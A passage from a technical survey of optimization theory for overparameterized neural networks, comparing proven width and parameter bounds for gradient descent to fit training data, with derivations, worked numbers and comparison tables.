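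m ≥ C·n⁵Λ/(λ0⁴δ³),

which is the bound that Nguyen and colleagues give for a network with one output and a trained first layer. It improves on n⁶ by a factor of n/Λ, which is at most the smaller of n and d.

Nguyen and colleagues mainly study autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input and so have d outputs. When they train only the first layer, their width bound is n⁵d⁴Λ/(λ0⁴δ³). They scale the outputs by 1/√d, which divides the kernel's smallest eigenvalue by d. The factor d⁴ appears because the bound has the fourth power of that eigenvalue in its denominator.

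### A sharper count of the changes in the kernel

The larger loss is in b. If each of the n² entries of a matrix has size R, their absolute values add up to n²R, but the square root of the sum of their squares is only nR. This root is the Frobenius norm, and it too is an upper bound on the spectral norm. Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, used it to reduce b from n² to n. They also replaced Markov's inequality by Bernstein's, which exploits the independence of the hidden units. The result is

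m ≥ C·(n⁴/λ0⁴) log³(n/δ),

with no condition on the inputs beyond λ0 > 0. Lowering the failure probability now costs only logarithms.

Song and Yang obtain smaller widths for data sets with further structure. Let H(w) be the n by n matrix with entries x_i·x_j where w is active on both inputs, and zeros elsewhere. The kernel K is the average of H(w_r) over the hidden units. Their conditions involve three numbers besides λ0:

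- α bounds the spectral norm of H(w) − E[H(w)]. The condition allows exceptions of probability γ, which they set to zero for simplicity.
- β bounds the spectral norm of the average of (H(w) − E[H(w)])².
- θ bounds the inner products: |x_i·x_j| ≤ θ/√n for every pair of different inputs.

Every data set meets these conditions with α = n, β = n² and θ = √n, so they help only when smaller values are possible. A bound on α alone reduces the required width to order n³α/λ0⁴. Adding the condition on θ gives n²α·max(1 + θ², α)/λ0⁴. Both widths also include a factor of log³(n/δ).

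β enters through a matrix Chernoff-type inequality for sums of independent random matrices. It shows that the initial kernel is within λ0/4 of its average once m ≥ C(β/λ0² + α/λ0) log(n/δ), where Du and colleagues needed (n²/λ0²) log(n/δ). But the movement of the weights still demands more width than this initial step.

For mutually perpendicular inputs, Song and Yang calculate λ0 = α = ½, β = ¼ and θ = 0, so a width of order n² log³(n/δ) is enough. In their experiment with 100 random inputs in 20 dimensions and 1,000 random weight vectors, the norm that α bounds never exceeded 6, although its largest possible value was 100.

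α is really Λ under another name. When γ = 0, the smallest valid α lies between Λ/4 and Λ. It is at most Λ because H(w) and its average are both positive semidefinite with no eigenvalue above Λ. For the lower limit, compare w with −w, which is active on exactly the inputs where w is inactive. H(w) is zero on the inputs where w is inactive, so the average of H can have norm at most α there. The same holds for −w and the remaining inputs. H(w) and H(−w) therefore have norm at most 2α each, and Λ is at most the sum of the two norms, or 4α.

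This calculation also closes a small gap in the proof. Song and Yang use α to bound the norm of H(w), but their condition bounds only the distance of H(w) from its average. For perpendicular inputs, for example, H(w) has norm 1 while α is ½. Replacing α with the correct bound, 2α, changes only the constant.

The two conditional widths are n³Λ/λ0⁴ and n²Λ·max(1 + θ², Λ)/λ0⁴. Because Λ is at least n/d, the second width can grow as slowly as n² only if n is at most a constant multiple of d.

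### Measuring the switches through Λ

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi reached nΛ³/λ0⁴ by working with J and the total movement of all the weights. The following calculation shows where the powers come from.

Let J₀ be the initial Jacobian, and let s_ri be +1 or −1 if unit r has switched on or off for input i, and 0 if it has not switched. For any vector u of length 1,

‖(J − J₀)ᵀu‖² = (1/m) Σ_r ‖Σ_i s_ri u_i x_i‖² ≤ Λ Σ_i p_i u_i²,

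where p_i is the share of hidden units that have switched on input i. The inequality is again the definition of Λ, applied to each unit separately. So the squared spectral norm of J − J₀ is at most Λ times the largest p_i. The smallest singular value of J starts at order √λ0, and it remains of that order as long as every p_i is below a small constant times λ0/Λ.

It remains to find how much movement it takes to switch a share p of the units on one input. Switching unit r on input i takes a move of at least |w_r(0)·x_i|. The cheapest way is to switch the pm units that start nearest to zero, whose distances from zero spread roughly evenly between 0 and a constant times p. The squares of these distances add up to order m·p³. Hence

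p³ ≤ C × (squared total movement)/m.

To keep p below order λ0/Λ, the squared movement per unit must stay below order (λ0/Λ)³. The exchange between error and distance, which works for ReLU networks as well, limits the squared total movement to order n/λ0. Dividing n/λ0 by (λ0/Λ)³ gives

m ≥ C·nΛ³/λ0⁴.

The squared movement per unit may be as large as order λ0/Λ for smooth activations, but only order (λ0/Λ)³ for ReLU. The required width therefore grows by a factor of (Λ/λ0)². In the earlier example with n = 1,000, Λ = 10 and λ0 = 0.05, it rises from 4 million to 160 billion hidden units, ignoring constant factors.

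Bounding each unit's movement separately gives the same result. If no unit moves farther than R, at most a fraction of about 0.8R of the units can switch on any given input, so R can be of order λ0/Λ. This means b = Λ, and with a = √Λ the general formula again gives nΛ³/λ0⁴. The improvement over n⁵Λ/λ0⁴ therefore comes from measuring the effect of the switches through Λ instead of adding up entries of K, and does not require bounding the total movement.

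### The bounds side by side

The table omits δ and logarithms. Every width in it must still be divided by λ0⁴.

| Bound | a | b | Width | Λ close to n | Λ = n/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | √n | n² | n⁶ | n⁶ | n⁶ |
| Nguyen and colleagues | √Λ | n² | n⁵Λ | n⁶ | n⁶/d |
| Song and Yang, λ0 > 0 only | √n | n | n⁴ | n⁴ | n⁴ |
| Song and Yang, with α | √Λ | n | n³Λ | n⁴ | n⁴/d |
| Song and Yang, with α and θ | √Λ | √(n·max(1 + θ², Λ)) | n²Λ·max(1 + θ², Λ) | n⁴ | at least n⁴/d² |
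| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | √Λ | Λ | nΛ³ | n⁴ | n⁴/d³ |

For n = 10,000 and d = 1,000, the last column goes from 10²⁴ in the top row to 10⁷ in the bottom row. The softplus bound has n²/d = 10⁵, which must still be divided by λ0² instead of λ0⁴.

Since Λ never exceeds n, nΛ³ is the smallest width in the table for every data set, up to constants and logarithms. Its advantage over Song and Yang's n⁴ disappears when the inputs cluster around one line. Song and Yang's theorems have the advantage of allowing any failure probability, with the required width growing only logarithmically as that probability shrinks. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's guarantee includes a failure probability of 1/n that extra width does not reduce.

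Song and Yang's condition on α also reduces the number of training steps, lowering the factor n²/λ0² in Du and colleagues' count to nΛ/λ0². This is still well above Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's factor of Λ/λ0.

Song and Yang also list two open problems proposed by the computer scientist Yin Tat Lee. The first is whether a width of order n is enough for ReLU networks, and the second is whether order n parameters in total are enough, in both cases ignoring logarithmic factors and quantities that depend on the data, such as λ0. The bound nΛ³/λ0⁴ is linear in n if Λ counts as such a quantity. But Λ is at least n/d, so for a fixed dimension d the bound grows at least as fast as n⁴.

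### When noise switches the units

The counts above assume that a unit switches only because its weights move, but noise in the inputs can also switch it. Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, analysed ReLU networks trained on a freshly distorted copy of every input at each step. The distortion, or mask, multiplies each coordinate by an independent Gaussian number with mean 1 and standard deviation κ. Similar noise arises in some forms of dropout, a method for reducing overfitting, and in training on data from imprecise sensors.

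Averaging over the masks blurs the jump in the ReLU's slope into a gradual rise, over a range proportional to κ. Kolomyaki and colleagues show that the expected loss is approximately the loss of this smoothed network plus a penalty on the weights. One might hope that the smoothing would bring back the smaller width for smooth activations, but their theorem does not achieve this. For K training steps, and initial weights with standard deviation τ, it requires

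m ≥ C·n⁴K²/(λ0⁴δ²τ²).

The factor n⁴/λ0⁴ matches a = √n and b = n. The factor 1/τ² appears because neurons with smaller initial weights start closer to the point where they switch on or off. Markov's inequality gives the factor K²/δ² if one bounds the expected movement and allows a failure probability of δ/K at each of the K steps.

The required width grows much faster than n⁴ because it also depends on the number of training steps, K. The theorem limits the step size to order λ0/n², so reducing the loss to a fraction ε of its initial value takes on the order of (n²/λ0²) log(1/ε) steps. Substituting this for K gives a width of order n⁸/λ0⁸, times log²(1/ε)/(δ²τ²).

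Even then, the expected loss on the undistorted inputs is only guaranteed to shrink geometrically to a nonzero floor, and one term in the bound on this floor is of order κ²τ²m²nd. Kolomyaki and colleagues note that the floor can be made as small as desired with small enough κ and τ. Reducing τ alone does not help because the required m grows as 1/τ², which makes τ²m² grow as well, so the noise itself has to be weak.

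A further condition of the theorem makes this stricter. It requires √Λ·φ̂ to be at most of order λ0/√n, where φ̂ is the largest value of

exp(−(w_r·x_i)²/(4κ²‖w_r⊙x_i‖²))

over all units, inputs and training steps, and w_r⊙x_i is the coordinate-by-coordinate product. Kolomyaki and colleagues expect the condition to be mild, since w_r·x_i is almost never exactly zero. But φ̂ is already close to 1 if a single unit comes much closer to zero than κ, relative to ‖w_r⊙x_i‖. For inputs spread over many coordinates, the closest of m random units starts at a relative distance of about 1/m. The condition therefore forces κ below roughly 1/m, which is noise so weak that it switches hardly any units at the start of training.

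## Training the last layer, both layers or many layers

The bounds so far apply to networks in which only the hidden weights are trained. Training only the output weights is much easier to analyse. With the hidden weights fixed at their random initial values, the network is linear in the trained weights and its tangent kernel never changes. Several proofs for networks with more than one trained layer build on this case. They show that the outputs of one wide layer stay well conditioned, and rely on the weights above it to fit the data.

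### Only the output weights

Let Φ be the n by m matrix with entries φ(w_r·x_i). Its ith row lists the outputs of all the hidden units on input i, which are called the features of that input. With the hidden weights frozen, the network's outputs are Φv, where v is the vector of output weights, and the loss is

½‖Φv − y‖².

This is ordinary least squares regression with m explanatory variables. The loss is convex in v, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a bad local minimum. If the rows of Φ are linearly independent, v = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y fits every label exactly, and gradient descent started from v = 0 converges to this solution, which has the smallest Euclidean norm of all exact solutions.

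The Jacobian with respect to v is Φ itself, whatever v is. Its rate of change, L in the proof for smooth activations, is therefore zero, and width has only one job, which is to make ΦΦᵀ invertible at the random initial weights. Let λ_φ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φ(Xw)φ(Xw)ᵀ over standard normal w. For activations of bounded slope, including the ReLU, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved that with high probability

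m ≥ C·n log²(n)/λ_φ

hidden units are enough. (Strictly, λ_φ must also exceed a threshold proportional to 1/n¹⁰⁰, which is negligible.)

The factor n appears because ΦΦᵀ is a sum of m rank-one matrices, one for each hidden unit, and each matrix's only non-zero eigenvalue is Σ_i φ(w_r·x_i)², which is of order n. When the hidden weights are trained instead, the largest eigenvalue of each unit's contribution is at most of order Λ, so about (Λ/λ0) log n units are enough to make the initial kernel well conditioned.

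This width is the best possible for last-layer training, up to the factor log²(n)/λ_φ. A sum of m rank-one matrices has rank at most m, so fewer than n frozen units cannot fit arbitrary labels. In the earlier example with n = 10,000 and d = 1,000, last-layer training needs at least 10,000 units, whereas counting weights suggests 10 units for training the hidden weights. Even so, the proven width bounds are better for last-layer training. The softplus bound nΛ/λ0² is at least of order n, because Λ is at least 1.

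Oymak and Soltanolkotabi conclude that there is no fundamental barrier to proving exact fitting at widths of order n. They also point out that practical networks often have far fewer hidden units per layer than training examples. Regression on random features cannot explain how those networks fit their data.

The eigenvalue λ_φ is not the same as λ0, and it can be much smaller. For the ReLU and two inputs at angle α, the averaged feature kernel has the entry

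(sin α + (π − α) cos α)/(2π).

For the three points spaced 120° apart, this gives λ_φ ≈ 0.45, slightly better than λ0 = 1/3. For those at −10°, 0° and 10°, it gives λ_φ ≈ 0.0004, about a fiftieth of λ0 ≈ 0.019. A ReLU unit's output changes continuously with its input, while its slope jumps, so nearby inputs are harder to tell apart by their features than by the slopes.

### Both layers of a ReLU network

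When both layers train, the tangent kernel is a sum K = G + H. The hidden weights contribute G, which is the kernel of the previous sections, except that its output weights now change too. The output weights contribute H = ΦΦᵀ/m, if the network is written as (1/√m) Σ_r a_r φ(w_r·x) with a_r = ±1 at the start. Neither matrix has a negative eigenvalue, so

λ_min(K) ≥ λ_min(H),

and a proof may ignore G altogether. For ReLU networks this avoids the main difficulty. G depends on the slopes, which jump when a unit switches. H depends only on the features, and when w_r moves by δ_r, the feature of unit r on input i changes by at most |δ_r·x_i|.

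Nguyen and colleagues used this observation for autoencoders, whose hidden weights form the encoder and whose output weights form the decoder. Reduced to a single output and leaving aside the failure probability, their two theorems require

- n⁵Λ/λ0⁴ hidden units if only the encoder trains,
- nΛ³/λ0⁴ hidden units if both layers train.

The first theorem rests on counting switches and adding up the changes in all n² kernel entries. In the second, let R be the total distance the hidden weights move. The proof bounds the change in H by

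(Λ/m)(2‖W(0)‖ + R)R,

where the spectral norm ‖W(0)‖ of the initial weights is of order √m. The change is therefore of order ΛR/√m, and it must stay below λ0/4. The decay of the error limits R to order √(nΛ)/λ0. Substituting this and solving for the width gives nΛ³/λ0⁴.

The gap is between two proofs, so it does not show that joint training needs less width. Nguyen and colleagues list Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's bound of nΛ³/λ0⁴ for training the first layer alone. Du and colleagues used the same method for both cases and obtained a slightly larger width for joint training, n⁶ log(m/δ)/(λ0⁴δ³), than for training the first layer alone.

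The proofs of the two bounds also rely on different eigenvalues. The theorems of Nguyen and colleagues define λ0 as the smaller of the slope eigenvalue and the feature eigenvalue. The encoder-only proof uses just the slope eigenvalue, while the joint proof relies on the feature eigenvalue. For the three points at −10°, 0° and 10°, switching to the joint bound lowers the required width by a factor of n⁴/Λ² ≈ 9, but the smaller eigenvalue raises it by a factor of about 6 million.

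### A gap in the joint proof, and a smaller width

One step of the joint proof bounds the spectral norm of Φ by √Λ‖W‖, which wrongly assumes that applying the ReLU to every entry of a matrix cannot increase its spectral norm. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has norm 1.41, and the ReLU raises the norm to 1.62 by replacing the −1 with 0. The error is large for random weights, because ReLU features are never negative and average about 0.4, so the norm of Φ is at least about 0.4√(mn). For mutually perpendicular inputs and a very wide network, the bound in the proof is about 2√m, which is too small once n exceeds 25.

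The gap can be closed, at least for the continuous flow, by following Φ instead of H. If the hidden weights move a total distance R, then the squared changes of all the features add up to at most

Σ_r Σ_i (δ_r·x_i)² ≤ Λ Σ_r ‖δ_r‖² ≤ ΛR²,

so no singular value of Φ changes by more than √Λ·R. The smallest one starts at order √(mλ_φ), which leaves room for R to be of order √(mλ_φ/Λ). By the exchange between error and distance, the weights travel at most order √(n/λ_φ) before the error is gone. Together these give

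m ≥ C·nΛ/λ_φ²,

on top of the n log²(n)/λ_φ units that make Φ well conditioned at the start. The exchange argument covers the movement of both layers at once, so the output weights need no separate bound.

Up to logarithms, this bound is never more than nΛ³/λ0⁴, where λ0 is the smaller of the two eigenvalues, so the conclusion of the joint theorem still holds for gradient flow. The bound also has the same form as the one for smooth activations, nΛ/λ0². The extra factor of (Λ/λ0)² for ReLU networks therefore comes from relying on the hidden weights' kernel. A proof that relies on the output weights avoids this factor, but it depends on an eigenvalue that is smaller when inputs lie close together.

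### Several outputs

The d outputs of an autoencoder multiply the two widths of Nguyen and colleagues by very different factors:

| What trains | One output | d outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | n⁵Λ/λ0⁴ | n⁵d⁴Λ/λ0⁴ |
| Encoder and decoder | nΛ³/λ0⁴ | ndΛ³/λ0⁴ |

The encoder-only bound has a factor of d⁴ because the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is d times smaller. As a result, each weight vector can move d times as far, and each switch matters d times as much.

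In the joint proof, the matrix H acts on each output separately and contains no output weights, so the number of outputs does not magnify its changes relative to λ0. The extra movement is also smaller, because the proof bounds the movement of all the hidden weights together, using the spectral norm of the decoder matrix. That norm is of order √m when the network is wide, whereas the matrix's Frobenius norm is √(md). The total movement therefore grows only by a factor of √d, and the required width by a factor of d. For 28 by 28 pixel images, d is 784 and d⁴ is about 3.8 × 10¹¹.

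This difference also comes from the proofs, and it is not evidence that freezing the decoder makes an autoencoder billions of times harder to train.

### Smooth activations and the scale of the initial weights

For smooth activations, Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021), in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*, trained both layers and reached a smaller power of n. (Their first author is not the Song of Song and Yang.) Their network has no factor of 1/√m in front. The hidden weights start with standard deviation ω₁ and the output weights with standard deviation ω₂, and the theorem requires

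ω₁ω₂ ≤ C/√(dm).

Two common schemes, the LeCun and He initialisations, belong to this family. The activation must have bounded first and second derivatives and vanish at zero, which softplus does after subtracting log 2. The output weights must also stay bounded during training, which the theorem assumes instead of proving. Ignoring logarithms, the required width is

m ≥ C·Λ√n/σ³.

Here σ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the n by n matrix with entries (x_i·x_j)^t, where t is a whole number chosen so that n is roughly d^t. In the paper's notation, σ is σ_min(X^{*t}).

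The factors are easiest to trace for ω₁ = 1. The smallest singular value of Φ is then of order σ√m, and the largest is at most of order √(mn). The Jacobian changes at a rate of order √Λ. Song and colleagues use the cruder estimate of the path length, the largest singular value times the initial error divided by the square of the smallest. That path must be shorter than the distance over which Φ stays well conditioned:

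√(mn)·‖e(0)‖/(mσ²) ≤ c·σ√m/√Λ,

which rearranges to m ≥ C·√(nΛ)·‖e(0)‖/σ³. The initialisation condition keeps each initial output to order 1/√d, so the vector of all n outputs has length of order √(n/d), which is at most √Λ. If the labels add no more than that, ‖e(0)‖ is of order √Λ, and the bound follows.

For evenly spread inputs, with Λ = n/d and σ constant, the width becomes n^(3/2)/d, so the number of hidden weights md is n^(3/2). This is smaller than the n² of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi by a factor of √n, but two conditions reduce the advantage.

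First, the theorem assumes the label vector has length at most 1, so a typical label is of size 1/√n. For labels of size 1, ‖e(0)‖ is of order √n, and the same calculation gives m ≥ C·n√Λ/σ³. With n = 10,000 and d = 100, ignoring constants, the required width rises from 10,000 to 100,000. The earlier bound n²/d gives 1 million.

The second condition comes from the rank of Φ. The proof bounds the smallest singular value of the Jacobian from below by that of Φ alone, which is zero when m < n. The formula n^(3/2)/d falls below n when d exceeds √n. For example, the MNIST training set of handwritten digits has 60,000 images with 784 pixels each, so the formula gives about 18,700 hidden units, but the proof needs at least 60,000. The proof therefore supports a parameter count of n^(3/2) only when d is at most about √n. Song and colleagues restrict their estimate to t ≥ 2, which keeps it in this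 range.

The saving over n² depends on how fast each layer learns. Without the factor 1/√m, the output weights contribute the kernel ΦΦᵀ, which grows in proportion to the width, while the kernel of the hidden weights does not. In a wide network the output weights therefore do nearly all of the fitting, and the hidden weights barely need to move. Replacing the crude path length by the sharper one, ‖e(0)‖ divided by the smallest singular value, lowers the condition on the movement to

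m ≥ C·√Λ·‖e(0)‖/σ².

Even for labels of size 1, this is at most of order n/σ². Apart from factors that depend on the eigenvalues, the main requirement is then the n log²(n)/λ_φ units needed at the start. In this scaling, training both layers provably takes about as much width as training the last layer alone, largely because the two procedures are almost the same.

Song and colleagues also tested how the balance between the layers affects accuracy. They trained a network on MNIST, then trained others to reproduce its outputs, holding the product ω₁ω₂ fixed and varying ω₂. Stochastic gradient descent fitted the training data at every setting, but accuracy on test images improved as ω₂/ω₁ grew. Their upper bound on the distance from linearised training tends to zero when ω₁ is much larger than ω₂, so training is then lazy. When ω₂ is much larger than ω₁, the bound grows without limit. They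 acknowledge that this allows training outside the kernel regime but does not prove that it happens.

### Widths and parameter counts in one table

Song and colleagues say in their introduction that their comparison table lists numbers of parameters, but several of its entries are widths. These include the entry for Zou and Gu (2019), who study networks with L hidden layers in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*. The table also labels Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's n² result as one for ReLU networks, but that result is for smooth activations. For ReLU networks and random points on the sphere, their parameter count is n⁴/d².

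Converting every entry to trainable weights gives the following, without logarithms and without factors for the kernel eigenvalues or the separation.

| Result | Entry | What the entry counts | Trainable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | n² | hidden weights, smooth activation | n² |
| Song and Yang | n² | width, for special data such as perpendicular inputs | n²d |
| Du and colleagues | n⁶ | width | n⁶d |
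| Zou and Gu | n⁸L¹² | width of every hidden layer | about n¹⁶L²⁵ |
| Song and colleagues | n^(3/2) | hidden weights, for d up to about √n | n^(3/2) |

The exponent for deep networks doubles because two neighbouring layers of width m have m² weights between them.

### Deep networks in which every layer is wide

A deep network repeats the step from inputs to hidden units, with each layer taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, proved a training guarantee for deep ReLU networks that requires only a minimum separation Δ between the inputs. The inputs have length 1 and share a constant last coordinate, which plays the part of a bias. All L hidden layers must be wide. The theorem asks for a width polynomial in n, L and 1/Δ, and its authors did not try to make the polynomial small. Zou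 and Gu put it at

n²⁴L¹²/Δ⁸

for each output, up to logarithms. For a thousand training points, n²⁴ alone is 10⁷².

The proof shows that the loss has two properties near the random initial weights. First, the gradient is large wherever the loss is large, so no nearby stationary point has a high loss. Second, although the ReLU makes the loss non-smooth, it is close enough to smooth that a small gradient step reliably lowers it. The bounds for both properties must hold across L layers without a factor that grows exponentially in L.

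This is possible because each initial weight has variance 2/m, so each layer's weighted sums have, on average, twice the squared length of its inputs. The ReLU then halves the squared length, so signals stay about the same size through many layers. It is harder to show that this still holds after small changes to the weights. Allen-Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the large exponent to a worst-case treatment of the ReLU's jumps in slope, and expect much smaller exponents for smooth activations.

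A concurrent theorem by Du and others covers smooth activations. Zou and Gu list its required width as 2^(O(L))·n⁴, divided by the fourth power of the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel defined layer by layer. The power of n is far lower, but the width grows exponentially with depth. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also object that nobody had shown how small this eigenvalue can be.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues choose to train only the weights between hidden layers. They warn that if all layers are trained, some choices of parameters make the process equivalent to training the last layer alone, a convex problem from which we learn little about deep learning. In the two-layer networks above, a change of scale can have this effect.

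Zou and Gu kept the assumptions on the data, again froze the output layer, and reduced the width of each hidden layer to

m ≥ C·n⁸L¹² log³(m)/Δ⁴

for each output. They proved a stronger lower bound on the gradient and a shorter bound on the distance the weights travel. The number of steps fell as well, from order n⁶L²/Δ² to n²L²/Δ, in both cases times log(1/ε) for a target loss ε. Stochastic gradient descent remains far more expensive in their analysis. With B examples per step, it requires n¹⁷L¹²/(B⁴Δ⁸) units per layer and output.

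### One wide layer

Practical networks are often wide near the input and narrower towards the output. *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (Nguyen and Mondelli, 2020) proved that width n in the first hidden layer alone is enough to train all the layers of such a network successfully. From the second hidden layer on, the widths may be constants that do not depend on n, but no layer may be wider than the one before it.

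The argument extends the least-squares case. Let F be the matrix of the first hidden layer's outputs on the n training inputs, and consider only the gradient with respect to the next weight matrix. This gradient is Fᵀ times the errors, passed backwards through the later layers. If the rows of F are linearly independent, it can vanish only when the passed-back errors vanish. Two conditions make sure that no error is lost on the way back:

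- The layers narrow towards the output, so multiplying by their weight matrices in the backward direction can preserve all the information.
- The slope of the activation is at least some γ > 0 everywhere, so no unit blocks the signal.

The second condition rules out the ReLU and softplus but allows a smoothed leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs.

The condition on the data is mild, since F only needs linearly independent rows at the start, which holds for almost every data set if the activation is analytic, as the smoothed leaky ReLU is. The initialisation is less natural, because the second weight matrix starts at or near zero and the later ones start large. The network's initial outputs are then close to zero, but a small change in the second matrix has a large effect on them, so training can remove the error with only small changes to the weights. Larger later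 matrices reduce the required change further, and if they are large enough, the smallest singular value of F only needs to be positive.

The first layer alone has nd weights in this example, so the total number of parameters is of order n only if d is held fixed. Nguyen and Mondelli describe the total as of order n, though, which they believe is the minimum for fitting arbitrary labels.

With LeCun's initialisation, the width of the first layer rises to

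n²·2^(O(L))/λ_φ²

for labels of constant size and at least as many inputs as dimensions. The inputs must have equal length, and λ_φ must be positive. In exchange for the low power of n, the width grows exponentially with depth. One of the conditions in the proof contains the factor (6/γ²)^L. For γ = 0.1, each additional layer therefore multiplies the required width by at least about 600. Under the L¹² of Zou and Gu, going from five hidden layers to six multiplies it by about 9.

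Quynh Nguyen, that paper's first author, returned to ReLU networks in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Networks…* (2021). The wide layer is now the last hidden one, directly below the output weights. Errors reach it without passing back through any activation, so slopes of zero do no harm. All layers train, but the proof has to follow only the last hidden layer's outputs. These change continuously with the weights, as Φ does in a two-layer network, so the proof doesn't have to count switches. The layer's width must grow as n, n² or n³, depending on the initialisation, and its outputs on the training inputs must be linearly independent at the start.

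### Close to the minimum number of parameters

Every theorem whose proof relies on the features of a single layer needs at least n units in that layer, for the same reason as last-layer training. Much narrower networks can still represent arbitrary labels, and Nguyen and Mondelli cite a result that √n units per layer are enough in a three-layer network. That result shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them.

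*Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2022) closes much of this gap. It proves that the tangent kernel of a deep network can be well conditioned with roughly n parameters in total and on the order of √n units per layer, up to logarithmic factors, and uses this result to derive a guarantee for gradient descent. The theorem assumes independent random inputs from a distribution with strong concentration properties, such as a Gaussian or the uniform distribution on a sphere, so it is not a worst-case bound.

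A short calculation shows why √n units can be enough. Take the weight matrix between two hidden layers. Its gradient on input i is the product of two vectors, the outputs h_i of the lower layer and the signal g_i that comes back from the output to the upper layer. The contribution of this matrix to the tangent kernel therefore has entries

(h_i·h_j)(g_i·g_j).

If both layers have √n units, the matrices of inner products h_i·h_j and g_i·g_j each have rank at most √n. Their entrywise product can have rank as high as the product of their ranks, which here is n. Training only the last layer uses only the first matrix, so it needs n units.

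| Theorem | Width | Wide layers | Condition on the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | n²⁴L¹²/Δ⁸ | all hidden layers | separation Δ |
| Zou and Gu | n⁸L¹²/Δ⁴ | all hidden layers | separation Δ |
| Nguyen and Mondelli, special initialisation | n | first hidden layer | independent first-layer outputs |
| Nguyen and Mondelli, LeCun's initialisation | n²·2^(O(L))/λ_φ² | first hidden layer | equal lengths, λ_φ > 0 |
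| Nguyen (2021) | n to n³ | last hidden layer | independent last-layer outputs |
| Bombari, Amani and Mondelli | about √n | none wider than order √n | random, strongly concentrated |

The table in Nguyen and Mondelli gives the first entry with Δ⁴ instead of Δ⁸. For inputs 0.01 apart, the two versions differ by a factor of 10⁸.

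## The smallest kernel eigenvalue and the worst case over data

In the ReLU bound nΛ³/λ0⁴, both Λ and λ0 depend on the sample size n. λ0 also depends on the input dimension d and, above all, on how close together the inputs lie. It can differ by an arbitrarily large factor between two data sets of the same size and dimension, and a 1,000-fold difference in λ0 is a 10¹²-fold difference in λ0⁴.

### Two inputs at a small angle

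For two inputs at angle θ, the averaged ReLU kernel has ½ on the diagonal and cos θ (π − θ)/(2π) off it. For angles below 90°, the smaller eigenvalue belongs to the vector (1, −1) and equals

λ0 = ½ − cos θ (π − θ)/(2π) ≈ θ/(2π) for small θ.

At θ = 0.01, or about half a degree, λ0 is about 0.0016 and 1/λ0⁴ is about 1.5 × 10¹¹. (The approximation θ/(2π) gives 1.6 × 10¹¹.)

The labels are hardest to fit when they take opposite values on the two nearly equal inputs. The network fits such labels mainly through hidden units that are active on just one of the two inputs, and these make up only a fraction θ/π of all units.

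A single pair of close inputs puts an upper bound on λ0, however well the other inputs are spread. The smallest eigenvalue λ0 is the minimum of aᵀKa over all unit vectors a, including those that are zero outside the close pair. Adding more data therefore cannot remove the bound.

In a fixed dimension, adding points eventually forces some of them close together. Among any 10,000 points on the unit sphere in three dimensions, some pair is at most about 0.038 apart, so λ0 is at most about 0.0064 and 1/λ0⁴ is at least about 6 × 10⁸. In d dimensions, the closest pair among n points is at most of order n^(−1/(d−1)) apart. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) also observes that, for deep networks of fixed input dimension and depth, the smallest kernel eigenvalue approaches zero as the sample grows.

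For softplus the smallest eigenvalue is smaller still, about 0.17θ², because its slopes barely differ between nearby inputs. The eigenvalue λ_φ of the ReLU features is about θ²/4. The width bounds for these two cases, nΛ/λ0² for softplus and nΛ/λ_φ² for ReLU networks with both layers trained, contain only the second power of the eigenvalue. All three bounds therefore grow as 1/θ⁴ when two inputs approach each other.

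### A bound from the separation

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved that for ReLU networks

λ0 ≥ Δ/(100n²).

The proof takes an arbitrary vector a of length 1 and adds up the entries a_i for the inputs x_i on which a random unit w is active. It shows that this sum is often far from zero. At least one entry, say a₁, has size 1/√n or more. With probability of order Δ/n, w lies within a distance of order Δ/n of the boundary where the unit turns on or off for x₁, but farther than that from the boundaries of all the other inputs. Moving w across the boundary for x₁ then changes whether the unit is active on x₁ alone, which changes the sum by a₁, so the sum must have size |a₁|/2 or more on at least one side.

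The mean square of the sum is therefore at least of order (Δ/n) × (1/n). One factor of 1/n comes from keeping w away from the other n − 1 boundaries, and the other from the fact that the vector a may be spread evenly over its n entries. The tangent kernel also multiplies each entry by x_i·x_j, which cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue when the inputs have length 1.

With this bound and the largest possible Λ, which is n, the ReLU width becomes

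nΛ³/λ0⁴ ≤ n × n³ × (100n²)⁴/Δ⁴ = 10⁸ × n¹²/Δ⁴.

Eight of the twelve powers of n come from λ0. For two-layer networks, Zou and Gu require a width of only n⁸/Δ⁴, up to logarithms. They present this as an improvement on the n⁹Λ³/Δ⁴ that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's theorem gives for separated data, and their bound is smaller even when Λ = 1.

The two theorems define Δ differently in that Zou and Gu leave out the distances to negated inputs. Negated inputs matter because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, so f(x) − f(−x) is linear in x for every two-layer ReLU network without biases. The three points spaced 120° apart and their negatives form a regular hexagon. Because the three points sum to zero, the network's outputs on them must have the same sum as its outputs on their negatives. So no such network, however wide, can output 1 on the three points and 0 on their negatives. Hence λ0 = 0, although neighbouring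 corners are one unit apart.

Zou and Gu rule out such cases by giving every input the same positive last coordinate μ. Each input is then at least 2μ away from the negative of every other input, so the two definitions agree whenever Δ ≤ 2μ. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) similarly appends a 1 to every input and rescales the result to length 1 before bounding the eigenvalue.

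### Products of coordinates

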